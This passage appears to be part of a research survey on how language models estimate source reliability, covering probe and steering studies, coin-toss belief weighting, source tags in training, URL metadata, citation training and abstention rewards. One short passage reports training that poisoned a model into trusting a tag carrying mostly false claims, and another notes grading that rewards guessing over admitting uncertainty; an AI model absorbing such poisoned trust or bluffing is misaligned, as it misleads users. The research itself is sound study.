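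Pradhan and Goley then tried to get the models to use their statistical knowledge in the chat. Telling them to evaluate all sources critically changed little. A more specific checklist asked whether each interval fitted the sample size, whether any correlation was higher than the data allowed and whether the method suited the study. It also told the models to give less weight to sources that failed. These are the resulting values of the index when the analyst stood alone:

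| Model | Impossible statistics | Impossible, with checklist | Valid statistics | Valid, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

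With the checklist, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 trusted the impossible statistics much less, but they also lost some trust in the valid ones. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist produced general distrust and did not help the models tell good statistics from bad. The reviews suggest that trust in the valid statistics fell because models that look for faults find them in valid claims too, and the checklist told them to penalize faults.

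Besides making the models more distrustful in general, the checklist helped them distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones, although it had to name the relevant checks in advance. The gap between the two widened in all six models, from at most 0.10 to between 0.11 and 0.28.

### Probes for methods and for numbers

For the internal tests, Pradhan and Goley used two of the open models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. They trained difference-of-means probes on the activation at the last token of the chat. One probe separated suitable methods from unsuitable ones. The other separated valid statistics from impossible ones, with the method description held constant. They trained each probe on one domain and tested it on another.

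At layer 8 of 64, the probe for methods reached an average AUROC of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. The probe for numeric validity reached 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance, and a small neural network did no better. Removing the direction that encodes text length lowered the OLMo methods score only to 0.79, and the amount of jargon couldn't explain the transfer either. The methods probe may detect more than style, because the unsuitable methods really were wrong for the question. Its signal could therefore be a crude measure of evidence quality.

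Pradhan and Goley argue that the models represent numeric validity when given a claim alone, because probes transferred in that setting with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88. But those averages count a probe that gets every comparison backwards as perfect. Probes trained on the disease claims ranked every impossible retention and advertising claim above the valid ones, which is an AUROC of 0, but the averages count these results as 1. Without this adjustment, the averages are about 0.40 and 0.46.

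The size of the numbers in the messages could explain the reversal. The impossible retention and advertising messages both contain unusually small p-values, while the impossible disease message contains an unusually high correlation. A probe that detects small numbers would transfer between retention and advertising but give reversed results on disease. The tests on isolated claims are therefore weak evidence for a general representation of validity that the chat could suppress.

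The chat also left some information about the statistics intact. In OLMo, a probe trained and tested on retention still separated valid from impossible intervals with an AUROC of 0.995. The models seem to encode what the numbers look like but lack a common signal for whether they are possible.

### Tracing the analyst's influence

To test whether the analyst's wording affects the estimate, the researchers applied causal tracing, mainly to Qwen. They made the model answer without reasoning and recorded the expected first digit of its estimate, $E_{\text{clean}}$. They then added random noise to the input vectors for the analyst's presentation, which changed the expected digit to $E_{\text{noise}}$. Finally, they repeated the noisy run while restoring the original activations at one layer for one group of tokens. The share of the change that this undid is

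$$\rho = \frac{E_{\text{restored}} - E_{\text{noise}}}{E_{\text{clean}} - E_{\text{noise}}}$$

Restoring the analyst's words had a large effect in the lower layers. Around layers 46 to 52, the last token became more important, presumably because the relevant information had reached it. The analyst's presentation therefore affects the estimate. The results were nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics, but the two versions differ by only a few characters, so noise that destroys the whole message would have similar effects on both even if the model treated the numbers somewhat differently.

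A second analysis, which handles this problem better, adds up how much each component of the model directly favors the analyst's number over the consensus. Replacing a suitable method with an unsuitable one lowered this total, but replacing valid statistics with impossible ones hardly changed it.

The analyst's wording mattered little when most of the other sources agreed with the analyst. Pradhan and Goley describe this as a gate that consensus controls. But the wording may have mattered less simply because the sources already gave similar figures, which left less disagreement to resolve.

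### A credibility signal for news brands

A model may have learned a good deal about a famous newspaper, whereas the analyst had no reputation. Liao and Cao (2026) studied this in *Brand-as-Memory*, mainly using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text. They rendered six neutral articles as screenshots under the names of eight outlets and asked, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" As the score, they measured the log-odds of "Yes" over "No".

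The scores ran from 6.32 for the *New York Times* to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer*. Their ranking correlated at 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets, but the margin of error is wide (0.26 to 1.00) because there were only eight outlets. A logo without the written name produced a similar ordering, as did screenshots with the articles and the question in Chinese or Spanish.

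A probe trained to separate the four highly rated outlets from the other four was 100% accurate at every layer, including the first. Liao and Cao don't accept this as evidence of a credibility signal, because with so few outlets a probe can recognize each name and memorize its label. They call this a string shortcut. To check for it, they gave the outlets arbitrary labels, and probes still averaged 64% accuracy.

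The probe could also have used page layout as a shortcut, because all four highly rated outlets appeared in a broadsheet layout and the other four in a tabloid layout. This would explain why the probe remained nearly perfect on outlets it wasn't trained on, whose names it couldn't have memorized.

Liao and Cao therefore trained a regression to predict the model's credibility score for an outlet it hadn't seen. The best $R^2$ was 0.79 (1 would be perfect prediction), at layer 19 of 28. Layout could account for part of this too. The published scores imply that using layout alone, by predicting each outlet's score as the average of the other three outlets with the same layout, would give an $R^2$ of about 0.49. The improvement over that baseline suggests a graded signal, though eight outlets are too few to measure it precisely.

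The patching test avoids the layout problem because it compares two tabloids. The researchers copied the last token's activation from a *Daily Mail* screenshot into a run with the same article under the *National Enquirer* name, and measured how far the score moved from the *Enquirer*'s toward the *Daily Mail*'s. Up to layer 17, copying moved the score at most 3% of the way. It moved the score 37% of the way at layer 19, 54% at layer 20 and 85% at layer 21.

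In these layers, information about the outlet starts to determine the answer at the last token. The model could have computed the outlet's credibility earlier, at the masthead tokens, and patching only the last token would not detect that.

Steering provides some evidence that the signal generalizes beyond the outlets used to find it. Liao and Cao found a direction for low credibility in the eight original outlets and added it to the activations for others, including NPR and Al Jazeera. This lowered their scores at 61% of the original rate.

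### Outlet and article in one judgment

The same study varied the quality of the articles. Both versions of an article gave the same facts, but one attributed them to named people and public records, while the other used anonymous sources and sensational language. The outlet's tier affected the credibility score about 1.8 times as much as the article's sourcing. The score averaged 1.58 for a highly rated outlet with a badly sourced article and −1.00 for a low-rated outlet with a well-sourced one.

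Liao and Cao interpret this as reputation overriding evidence, but they asked whether the *source* is trustworthy, and an outlet's history is good evidence about that. One neutral article shouldn't make the *National Enquirer* trustworthy. Asking whether the reported claims were true would have revealed more about belief.

When asked whether the article cited specific named sources, records or figures, the model gave answers that depended strongly on the article and hardly at all on the outlet, so it could assess the sourcing separately. For the credibility question, however, information about the outlet and the article reached the answer in the same layers. Copying activations transferred 76% of the outlet's effect and 75% of the article's, averaged over layers 19 to 21. By that point the model seems to have combined the two into one judgment, so a signal for that judgment can't serve as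 a separate estimate of the source's reliability.

The outlet signal also makes errors that seem to reflect newspapers' reputations. It ranked the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, although Media Bias/Fact Check rates the *Mirror* as somewhat more factual. Those ratings are not a count of correct and incorrect claims, so even perfect agreement with them would not show whether the signal follows accuracy or the opinions about newspapers in the training text.

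### The weight behind a belief

How much evidence supports a belief is a further question, because two people can make the same prediction with very different amounts of evidence. Suppose one has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen twenty heads in forty. If every possible bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses is

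$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Both people should give heads a probability of 0.5. But if the next toss is heads, the first should raise that to 3/5, or 0.60, and the second only to 22/43, or 0.51.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief. Its weight is the number of new observations it is worth. To measure the weight, they gave models old evidence with a share $\pi$ of heads, added $m$ new tosses with a share $\kappa$ of heads, and fitted the new prediction to both:

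$$p_{\text{new}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

The slope $a$ measures the influence of the old evidence, and $S$ measures the influence of the new tosses. An ideal observer has $a = n/(n+m+2)$ and $S = m/(n+m+2)$, so the weight $w$ equals $n$. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the slopes are 0.78 and 0.195, and the weight is 64. A model with slopes of 0.55 and 0.35 would treat the same 64 tosses as if they were about 25 tosses.

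Li and colleagues tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave the 64 tosses either as a full record of outcomes or as a summary stating the number of heads and tails. They then asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, or for the probability that the next toss would be heads. The weight should be 64 every time. These are the results for four of the larger models:

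| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, the weight was 20 to 53 for a record and 9 to 151 for a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The problem also appears without the regression, in a comparison of records and summaries for which a model gave almost the same estimate. When the same 16 tosses were added to each, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record in four of six models. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary.

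### Looking for a stored weight

Li and colleagues propose that the models store no count of the evidence and compute the answer from the text each time. They tried several ways to put a weight into a model's activations. In one, they added the average difference in activations between 64-toss and eight-toss records to the activations for a short record. In Llama-3.1-8B, the short record's weight stayed between 3 and 5, compared with 17 for a real 64-toss record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it stayed between 2 and 3, compared with 21. Copying the last few activations of a long record into a short one didn't transfer the weight either.

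Steering with a direction for more heads changed the models' predictions. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new coin tosses removed at least three quarters of the change, while a passage about a library left it in place. Beliefs formed from a real record of tosses kept over 40% of their content after the same 16 tosses. Qwen3.8-27B retained the artificial change at least as well as a natural one, so this kind of steering doesn't always produce a fragile belief.

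The researchers also prevented later tokens in Llama from attending to the first 48 of the 64 outcomes. The record's influence on the prediction fell to 34% of its original level and the weight to 29%. This fits the idea that the model rereads the evidence, but it doesn't rule out a stored weight in a form the researchers didn't test, such as one spread across all the tokens of the record.

Reasoning largely solved the problem. Three Qwen models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, and 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67 in either format. If a model miscounted, it usually answered from the wrong count, as Qwen3.8-27B did in 179 of the 183 cases where the true and written counts gave different answers.

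Without long reasoning, some proprietary models did much better than the open ones. Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning switched off, gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 64. Claude Opus 5.5 gave them 66, but its reasoning can't be switched off entirely. GPT-6 Sol gave a record of the tosses a weight of 67 to 72, but a summary of them only 39 to 49. Outsiders can't read these models' activations, so they can't tell whether any of the models stores a weight or calculates it quickly when needed.

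### Sources that are right 95% or 55% of the time

Li and colleagues also replaced the tosses with a source that reports the probability of heads. The prompt describes the source's past reports as accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. An ideal observer needs some assumption about what happens when the source is wrong. The simplest is that its report then contains no information, so a source with reliability $r$ that reports a probability $s$ should lead to the prediction

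$$p = rs + \frac{1-r}{2}$$

If the source reports 0.75, the prediction should be about 0.74 for the better source and 0.64 for the worse one. New tosses then provide evidence about both the source and the coin. After 12 heads in 16 tosses, the probability that the source is right should rise to about 99% for the better source and 82% for the worse one. After four heads in 16 tosses, it should fall to about 1% or less for both, and the observer should rely almost entirely on the tosses.

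A model that follows this reasoning should discount an unreliable source at the start and drop any source that the tosses contradict. Of the six models in this test, only Qwen3-32B did both when asked about the next 100 tosses. Its initial estimate followed the better source's number with a slope of 0.99 and the worse source's with a slope of 0.82. The ideal slopes are 0.95 and 0.55, so even this model discounted the worse source far too little. After 16 tosses, the better source retained 83% of its influence on the estimate and the worse source retained 45%.

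No other model showed the full pattern. Qwen3-8B treated both sources alike at first but abandoned the worse one more readily after seeing the tosses. Gemma-3-12B discounted the worse source but did not drop it when the tosses contradicted it. Llama-3.1-8B neither discounted the worse source nor abandoned it more readily. Reasoning helped less here than with plain counts because the models handled a source's accuracy differently. Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the source and used only the tosses, while Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right.

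### Reputation, style or reliability

The strongest evidence from inside the model is for two signals, one for how credible a news outlet seems and one for whether a method looks suitable. Both signals generalize beyond the examples used to find them, and both kinds of information affect the model's output. But neither signal has been shown to track a source's accuracy when the source looks more or less accurate than it is, so neither can yet be called a calibrated estimate of reliability.

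Models' behavior suggests that they have only a rough estimate of a source's reliability. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated news sources before deciding how far to update on the sources' claims. These ratings correlated at 0.41 with reference ratings. Across the whole study, the size of the updates correlated at only 0.03 with a source's reliability and at 0.07 with its popularity. Newer and larger models were better at distinguishing true claims from false ones but no better at taking source reliability into account.

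Different aspects of the evidence also affect models separately. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 responded only weakly to track records, but its choices shifted by 70.2 points depending on whether reports came from independent observations. GPT-6 Sol always followed the better track record, and independence shifted its choices by only 0.7 points. If these models computed a single value for how much a report is worth, we might expect both factors to affect both models. However, GPT-6 Sol may follow the track record whenever one is better, which would hide any sensitivity to independence.

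Researchers have so far found signals for reputation and method but no calibrated estimate of reliability, and how a model weighs evidence seems to depend on rereading the text. They have studied only open models, and mostly not the ones that respond best to track records. A more direct test would give unfamiliar sources different track records while keeping their names, style and claims the same, and train a probe to detect the difference. If the probe worked on new sources, and steering along its direction changed how much the model believed a source's next claims, that would be good evidence that the model has a separate estimate of reliability.

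## Teaching models which sources to trust during training

A source can also build up a track record in the training text, without a prompt describing it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) gave two invented sources different records this way, then measured how much a model learned from each source's new statements. The sources were random six-character strings, so any difference in how the model treated them must have come from the training. The researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning, meaning that ordinary next-token training changes how much a model learns from later text, depending on cues to how useful that text is.

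### Learning from tagged definitions

The data contain six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. An alias such as xyz replaces each name. The training text contains question-answer pairs about the aliases and, as separate documents, short definitions that each consist of a tag, an alias and a real name.

In the first stage, one tag marks reliable definitions. For example, it might mark a definition that identifies xyz as Cleopatra, and elsewhere in the data the answer to "What did xyz do?" is "Queen". The other tag marks unreliable definitions, such as one that identifies abc as Socrates when the question-answer pairs place abc in the UK. Each tag introduces definitions for 1,000 people. The model predicts the answers better if it uses the reliable definitions and ignores the unreliable ones.

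The second stage introduces new people and contains only definitions. For example, a definition with the reliable tag links the alias bgn to Darwin, and one with the unreliable tag links qwe to Curie. The researchers then ask questions about the new aliases and score the answers as if every new definition were correct, so the two groups differ only in their tags. A model that has absorbed the definition of qwe should answer "scientist" when asked what qwe did, but the model in the paper's illustration answers "king".

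The researchers finetuned Pythia-2.8B in this way 20 times, with new aliases, tags and groupings each time. The model answered questions about people more accurately when their definitions had the reliable tag, though the paper describes the differences as "small but significant". The training loss on the definitions was almost the same for both tags, so the model had memorized both kinds about equally well but made more use of those tagged reliable when answering questions. The second stage contained no questions and so didn't reward this difference, which the model had carried over from the first stage.

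The gap was larger when the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. But in the second stage, some definitions had a third tag that the model had never seen, and the model named the people in those definitions more accurately than the people whose definitions had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know why. The two-stage naming result is therefore clearer evidence that the model learned to discount a bad source than that it learned to trust a good one. When they trained on both stages' data together, accuracy was higher with the reliable tag than with the new one.

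The effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. That makes sense, because a model can detect the unreliable tag's errors only if it has learned, for instance, that Socrates did not live in the UK. GPT-Neo and Llama 2 models also showed the effect, while results for T5-3B were mixed. A small transformer trained from scratch on lists of numbers showed a weak version of it, so the effect doesn't require language pretraining.

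The tag's effect depends on word order. When the definition put the real name before the alias, the tag generally made no difference. This fits a known weakness of language models, which often fail to learn "B is A" from "A is B". A source's record might therefore affect what a model learns from one sentence but not from another with the same meaning.

### When the tag and the other text disagree

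In the experiments so far, one tag's definitions always matched the question-answer pairs and the other's never did. The researchers also tested tags that predicted consistency less well. When half of each tag's definitions matched the pairs, the tags did not predict which definitions were consistent, and the model ignored them. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable tag 5%, the model absorbed the reliable tag's rare wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's rare correct ones.

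This is the closest the experiment comes to separating a source from its claims. The model gave more weight to a source's general record than to whether the definition fitted what it had read about that person. A careful reader would probably do the opposite, since the question-answer pairs bear directly on who the person is. However, the researchers measured this by asking for the name behind the alias, and only the definitions contain names, so the model may have recalled the one name it had seen with that alias.

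In this experiment, a tag counts as reliable if it helps to predict other training text. The claim that xyz is Cleopatra is true only because of the question-answer pairs that the researchers wrote. If those pairs repeated a popular conspiracy theory instead, the tag of a site that promoted the theory would count as reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues themselves warn that widespread falsehoods could support each other and so mislead a model about which sources to trust.

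Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept the claims in a tag that always helped to predict the document that followed, even though most of those claims were false. They included some true claims to keep the tag from becoming a sign of falsehood. In one of their examples, the resulting model dismissed the true account as outdated.

### Why ordinary training has this effect

The researchers' main explanation concerns gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let $g_D$ be the gradient for a definition, $g_Q$ the gradient for a question about the same person, and $\phi$ the angle between them. After a small training step of size $\eta$ on the definition, the loss on the question is roughly

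$$L_Q(\theta - \eta\, g_D) \approx L_Q(\theta) - \eta\,|g_D|\,|g_Q|\cos\phi$$

Learning a definition also improves the answer if the gradients for the definition and the question point in similar directions, but if they are at right angles, the model can memorize the definition without getting better at answering the question. That would explain why answer accuracy could differ even when the losses on the definitions were equal.

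The researchers measured these gradients after the first stage, before the model had seen any of the new definitions. The cosine was higher and the gradients were longer for definitions with the reliable tag. Both differences make the last term in the formula larger. So the first stage had left the model with weights that would make it learn more from new definitions with the reliable tag.

The cause of the gradient alignment is less clear. Each update in ordinary training uses only a small batch of examples, and earlier theoretical work suggests that this favors weights where different batches have similar gradients. This tendency should weaken as batches grow. Implicit meta-learning weakened with larger batches and almost disappeared when each update used the whole dataset, but accuracy also fell on every kind of question, so the effect may have weakened for another reason.

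Alternatively, the model might store each definition with its tag and look up the tag when it answers. The researchers tested this with linear probes on the activations for questions about an alias. With the standard word order, the probes could not tell which tag the definition had carried, or even whether the alias had a definition. They succeeded when the alias came before the tag. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, but in the standard setup the tag's track record seems to have affected how much the model learned without leaving a trace of the tag that the probes could detect.

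*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) instead describes the effect as inference, where the model infers which source is reliable because that hypothesis best explains the rest of its training data. This is compatible with the gradient account, which concerns how such an inference could end up in the weights. But if the model does infer reliability, the failed probes give no evidence that it stores the estimate in a form it could retrieve later.

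### Two news sources with conflicting descriptions

In these experiments, each person had only one definition, so the sources never contradicted each other. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports a test with contradictory sources. The researchers finetuned the largest GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 chatbots, the data also included descriptions with no source, each of which agreed with one of the outlets. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots do.

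| Share of unsourced descriptions that agreed with TechNews | How often the model followed TechNews on the other chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

Both outlets described each of the 20 test chatbots, so counting claims could not have favored either one. The model must have used what it learned from the first 40.

The model may not have estimated anyone's reliability, though. Ordinary prediction of the next unsourced text would give the same answer, as with the invented newspapers that Llama 2 came to prefer. The researchers also tried to get the model to act like the chatbot that the better source described, but their early results were inconclusive.

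Labels without such a record have worked less well. Stated credibility had little effect in *Believe It or Not*, and *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found that finetuning models on documents that flag a claim as false makes them believe the claim. According to *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report on that work, this held even for documents presented as coming from a debunked conspiracy website. In a small experiment described in *gabeorosan's Shortform*, models mostly ignored flat denials, but belief fell when a document named a known fiction author or had a credible expert reject the claim. One plausible reason the random tags worked better is that models saw hundreds of examples of what those tags predicted, but had only the wording of a warning label to learn from.

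### Traces of when a model learned something

Models also learn a kind of provenance that nobody labels. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions and answers in sequence. Each set covered different famous people under aliases, and the sets were otherwise alike. The researchers averaged the model's activations for test questions about each set, and the six averages lay along a single direction in the order of training.

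Linear probes distinguished people in the earliest set from people in the latest with over 90% accuracy, including people the probes had not been trained on. Sets that were closer together in training were harder to separate. The researchers also trained a model on two sets and then finetuned it to report which one an alias came from. It was right 79.8% of the time on aliases left out of that finetuning, compared with 50% for guessing.

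The direction mostly reflects how recently the model saw the material. Training on an old set again moved that set's average to the most recent end. Training longer on a set moved its average the same way, so the signal doesn't reflect recency alone. The signal survived 30 passes over all six sets shuffled together, although probe accuracy fell to about 63%. The researchers matched the sets on statistics such as the model's confidence and the size of its activations to check whether these could explain the results. The probes still worked at most token positions.

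Information about when a model learned a fact could be useful in principle. Synthetic document finetuning implants facts together, late in training, so a model might be able to recognize them as a group. A model choosing between an old and a new prime minister might prefer the name it learned later. But developers usually shuffle pretraining text, so the order in which a model learns two facts is weak evidence of which became true more recently.

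The signal also seems to attach to people more than to individual claims. In another test, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and the signal disappeared after mixed training. Telling apart two contradictory claims about one person would require a signal tied to each claim. The researchers leave contradictory data to future work and don't claim that models use the signal when they answer ordinary questions.

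### Web addresses in pretraining

Pretraining normally discards a web page's address, which identifies the source of the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. The model could read the domain name but was not trained to predict it. They used plain documents for the last 10%, because a model trained only with domain names did badly without them.

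They mainly measured how quickly models learned. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. Ordinary training reached 55.7% on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Training with addresses therefore took a third less text to reach the same score, although each figure comes from a single training run.

On TruthfulQA, one of the ten benchmarks, the score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, which is weak evidence of greater truthfulness. If each of the 817 questions counts as right or wrong, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points from chance variation alone. The ordinary model with more data scored 37.8%, as did one trained on text chosen by a quality filter, so most of the gain can be achieved without giving the model information about sources.

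Replacing each address with a random string left the average at 56.7%. Marking which pages came from the same source was therefore enough, even without naming the source. Short topic labels written by another language model did almost as well, at 56.6%. Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, as in implicit meta-learning, or it may just organize the corpus better without learning anything about the quality of each group. The result for topic labels fits the second explanation slightly better, since a page's topic is weak evidence of whether its source can be trusted.

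Readable addresses do matter when someone uses the finished model. Accuracy on a commonsense test was 60.9% when the address of a trivia site, www.factmonster.com, came before the question, compared with 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan. The model had evidently learned to associate different kinds of site with different kinds of text. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also raised accuracy by about six points, even though the site doesn't exist and so has no track record. The model was probably responding to the words in the address, which suggest a quiz with correct answers.

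Labels can even remove a reason for a model to resolve a disagreement between sources. In the earlier case of ninety documents copied from a weak source and ten from a better one, a model given the labels can predict every answer without working out which source is right. The final training stage, on plain text, then again rewards a probability of 0.90 for the majority's answer.

### Which labels help

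*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) reported less favorable results. Fan and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on educational web pages paired with their full web addresses, quality scores or topic labels. Only the addresses sped up training. A model trained with addresses matched the standard model's 100-billion-token results after 60 billion tokens, but only when the test prompt contained five worked examples. Without examples, the two models' average scores after 100 billion tokens were nearly equal, at 46.9% and 46.7%. Longer prompts may help because they give the model more clues about what kind of document it is reading. Fan and colleagues also could not reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' two-stage method, possibly because of differences in data, models and scoring.

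A follow-up, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, revised the conclusion about addresses. Quality scores can help too if they are fine enough. The coarse scores had only three possible values, because the dataset had already excluded the worst pages, while the finer scores ran from 25 to 50. These are average results on nine benchmarks after 100 billion tokens, with each label placed before the text:

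| Label | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full address | 47.7 |
| Domain name only | 47.2 |
| Rest of the address only | 46.9 |
| "https://" only | 46.6 |
| Fine quality score | 47.3 |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6 |
| Fine topic and format | 47.3 |
| Coarse topic and format | 46.7 |
| Five tokens with no meaning | 47.1 |

The differences are small, and even the five meaningless tokens raised scores by 0.4 points. The model's attention to those tokens differed between documents of low, medium and high quality, so it may have used them to sort documents by quality without being told to. Full addresses also lowered the training loss faster, but Fan and colleagues attribute this to copying, because the end of an address often summarizes the page. The "https://" at the start received much of the model's attention but contributed nothing to the benchmark scores.

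In the same study, probes of the models' internals predicted document quality better after training with addresses or fine-grained quality scores than after standard training. This is some evidence that labels strengthen an internal signal about the source or the text. But "quality" here means educational value, as estimated by a classifier trained on another language model's ratings, so a clear and detailed lesson on a discredited theory could score well.

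### Learning to cite a document

A model could use its sources more directly if it remembered which document supported each fact. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to teach this to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They made 100,000 documents out of facts about fictitious people and gave each document an identifier. They trained the model on all the documents, then finetuned it to answer questions about half of them and add the identifier of the supporting document. They tested it on questions about the other half.

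Putting the identifier once at the start or end of a document mostly failed, apparently because the model linked it to the whole document and not to single facts. Repeating it after every sentence worked. With identifiers made from parts of the people's surnames, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. That share was 39.8% with random eight-digit identifiers, which the model can't guess from the names in the question, so it must have learned to connect facts with documents.

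Repeating the identifier made the training text about 80% longer. The researchers also found a method that adds less text, which puts the identifier once at the end of each document and has the model recite the rest of the document before citing it. Both methods required several copies of each document with the sentences in a different order. Metadata conditioning places the web address at the start, where identifiers did poorly in this test, so a model trained this way probably could not cite its sources without further training.

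Citation accuracy also doesn't measure whether an answer is true. A model that repeated an error from a document and cited that document would get full marks. Each fact in this corpus appears in exactly one document (apart from the reordered copies), so the model never had to choose between sources. Combining citation with a check on the sources would still be useful, because a person could then trace a wrong answer to the text behind it.

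### An experiment where the majority is wrong

Nearly all of these studies measure benchmark scores, training speed, citation accuracy or agreement with other text. None of these results show what a model believes when a reliable minority contradicts an unreliable majority. In that case, learning which sources agree with the rest of the corpus could make a model worse.

Suppose the two sources from the earlier example, which are right 60% and 95% of the time, independently answer many yes-or-no questions, and the weak one again accounts for 90% of the documents. The weak source always agrees with the majority, because it is the majority. The better source agrees with it when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 59% of cases. A learner that judges reliability by agreement will rank the weak source far above the better one. If the weak source answers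 A and the better one answers B, different ways of learning would lead to very different credences:

| What the learner does | Credence in A |
|---|---|
| Counts documents | 0.90 |
| Judges each source by its agreement with most documents | Close to 1 |
| Knows both accuracies but treats every copy as independent | 0.999 |
| Weighs each source once by its real accuracy | 0.07 |

To reach 0.07, a model needs some evidence of accuracy that doesn't come from counting, and mathematics could supply it. Each invented source would publish worked sums and short biographies, and would be equally accurate in both. The errors in the sums should be random, because Krestnikov's larger models could favor correct answers over random errors even when the errors were more common. The model could then learn from the sums which sources are accurate, but it would have no way to check the biographies themselves.

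A second corpus should swap the sources' track records, as Zhang and colleagues did in prompts. How much a source publishes should also be unrelated to its accuracy. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) uses this control in an artificial internet for testing search agents, so an agent can't succeed just by trusting the sites with the most articles.

Next-token loss would still reward 0.90 when a question names no source, so the experiment needs a further step. The researchers would finetune the model on correct answers to a few unrelated biographical questions where the majority was wrong and a few where it was right. They would do the same with a model whose source labels had been shuffled. If only the model with genuine labels then moved toward 0.07 on new questions, it must have learned something about the sources that it could apply to their claims. New questions with a correct majority would show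 whether the model had merely learned to reject common answers. The researchers could then use a probe, tested on new sources as suggested earlier, to look for a separate estimate of reliability.

Work from 2026 addresses parts of this problem, mostly with sources given in a prompt. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes experiments in which fictional informants have identical records but the kind of claim they make varies. It also cites evidence that models can adjust their trust in other agents based on earlier interactions. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) lists how to choose between conflicting sources as an open question. It proposes asking a model the same question with true updates, plausible false updates and insufficient evidence, and counting how often it changes its answer when it shouldn't.

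Training can also unintentionally change how much a model relies on sources. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning made the verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter fact-checking agent depend more on source labels, even though the reward did not include them. The study treats any verdict change caused by a label as an error. That is reasonable when the evidence alone settles the claim, but if two equally detailed reports conflict, the verdict should follow the more reliable source.

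## Rewards based on checked answers and real events

Next-token training rewards a model for matching text, while reinforcement learning can reward it for correct answers if someone can establish which answers are correct. How far this reward can move a model away from its training text depends on where the correct answers come from. People often write answer keys from the same encyclopedias and news pages that the model trained on. The outcome of an event that happened after the text was collected can't have been in it, and the result of a calculation doesn't depend on anyone's testimony.

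### Rewards that allow "I don't know"

The simplest reward gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. "I don't know" then always earns zero, while even a wild guess earns a little on average, so a model that maximizes its score never abstains. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs the model might have. They also found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers this way. On those nine, a model that admits uncertainty will score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses.

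Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, used three rewards: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability $q$ of being correct, answering earns on average

$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot(-1) = 2q - 1$$

This is above zero only if $q$ is above 0.5, so the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. Kalai and colleagues suggest a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$. A threshold of 90% requires a penalty of nine points. They want test questions to state the threshold, because otherwise the question doesn't show how much caution the grader expects.

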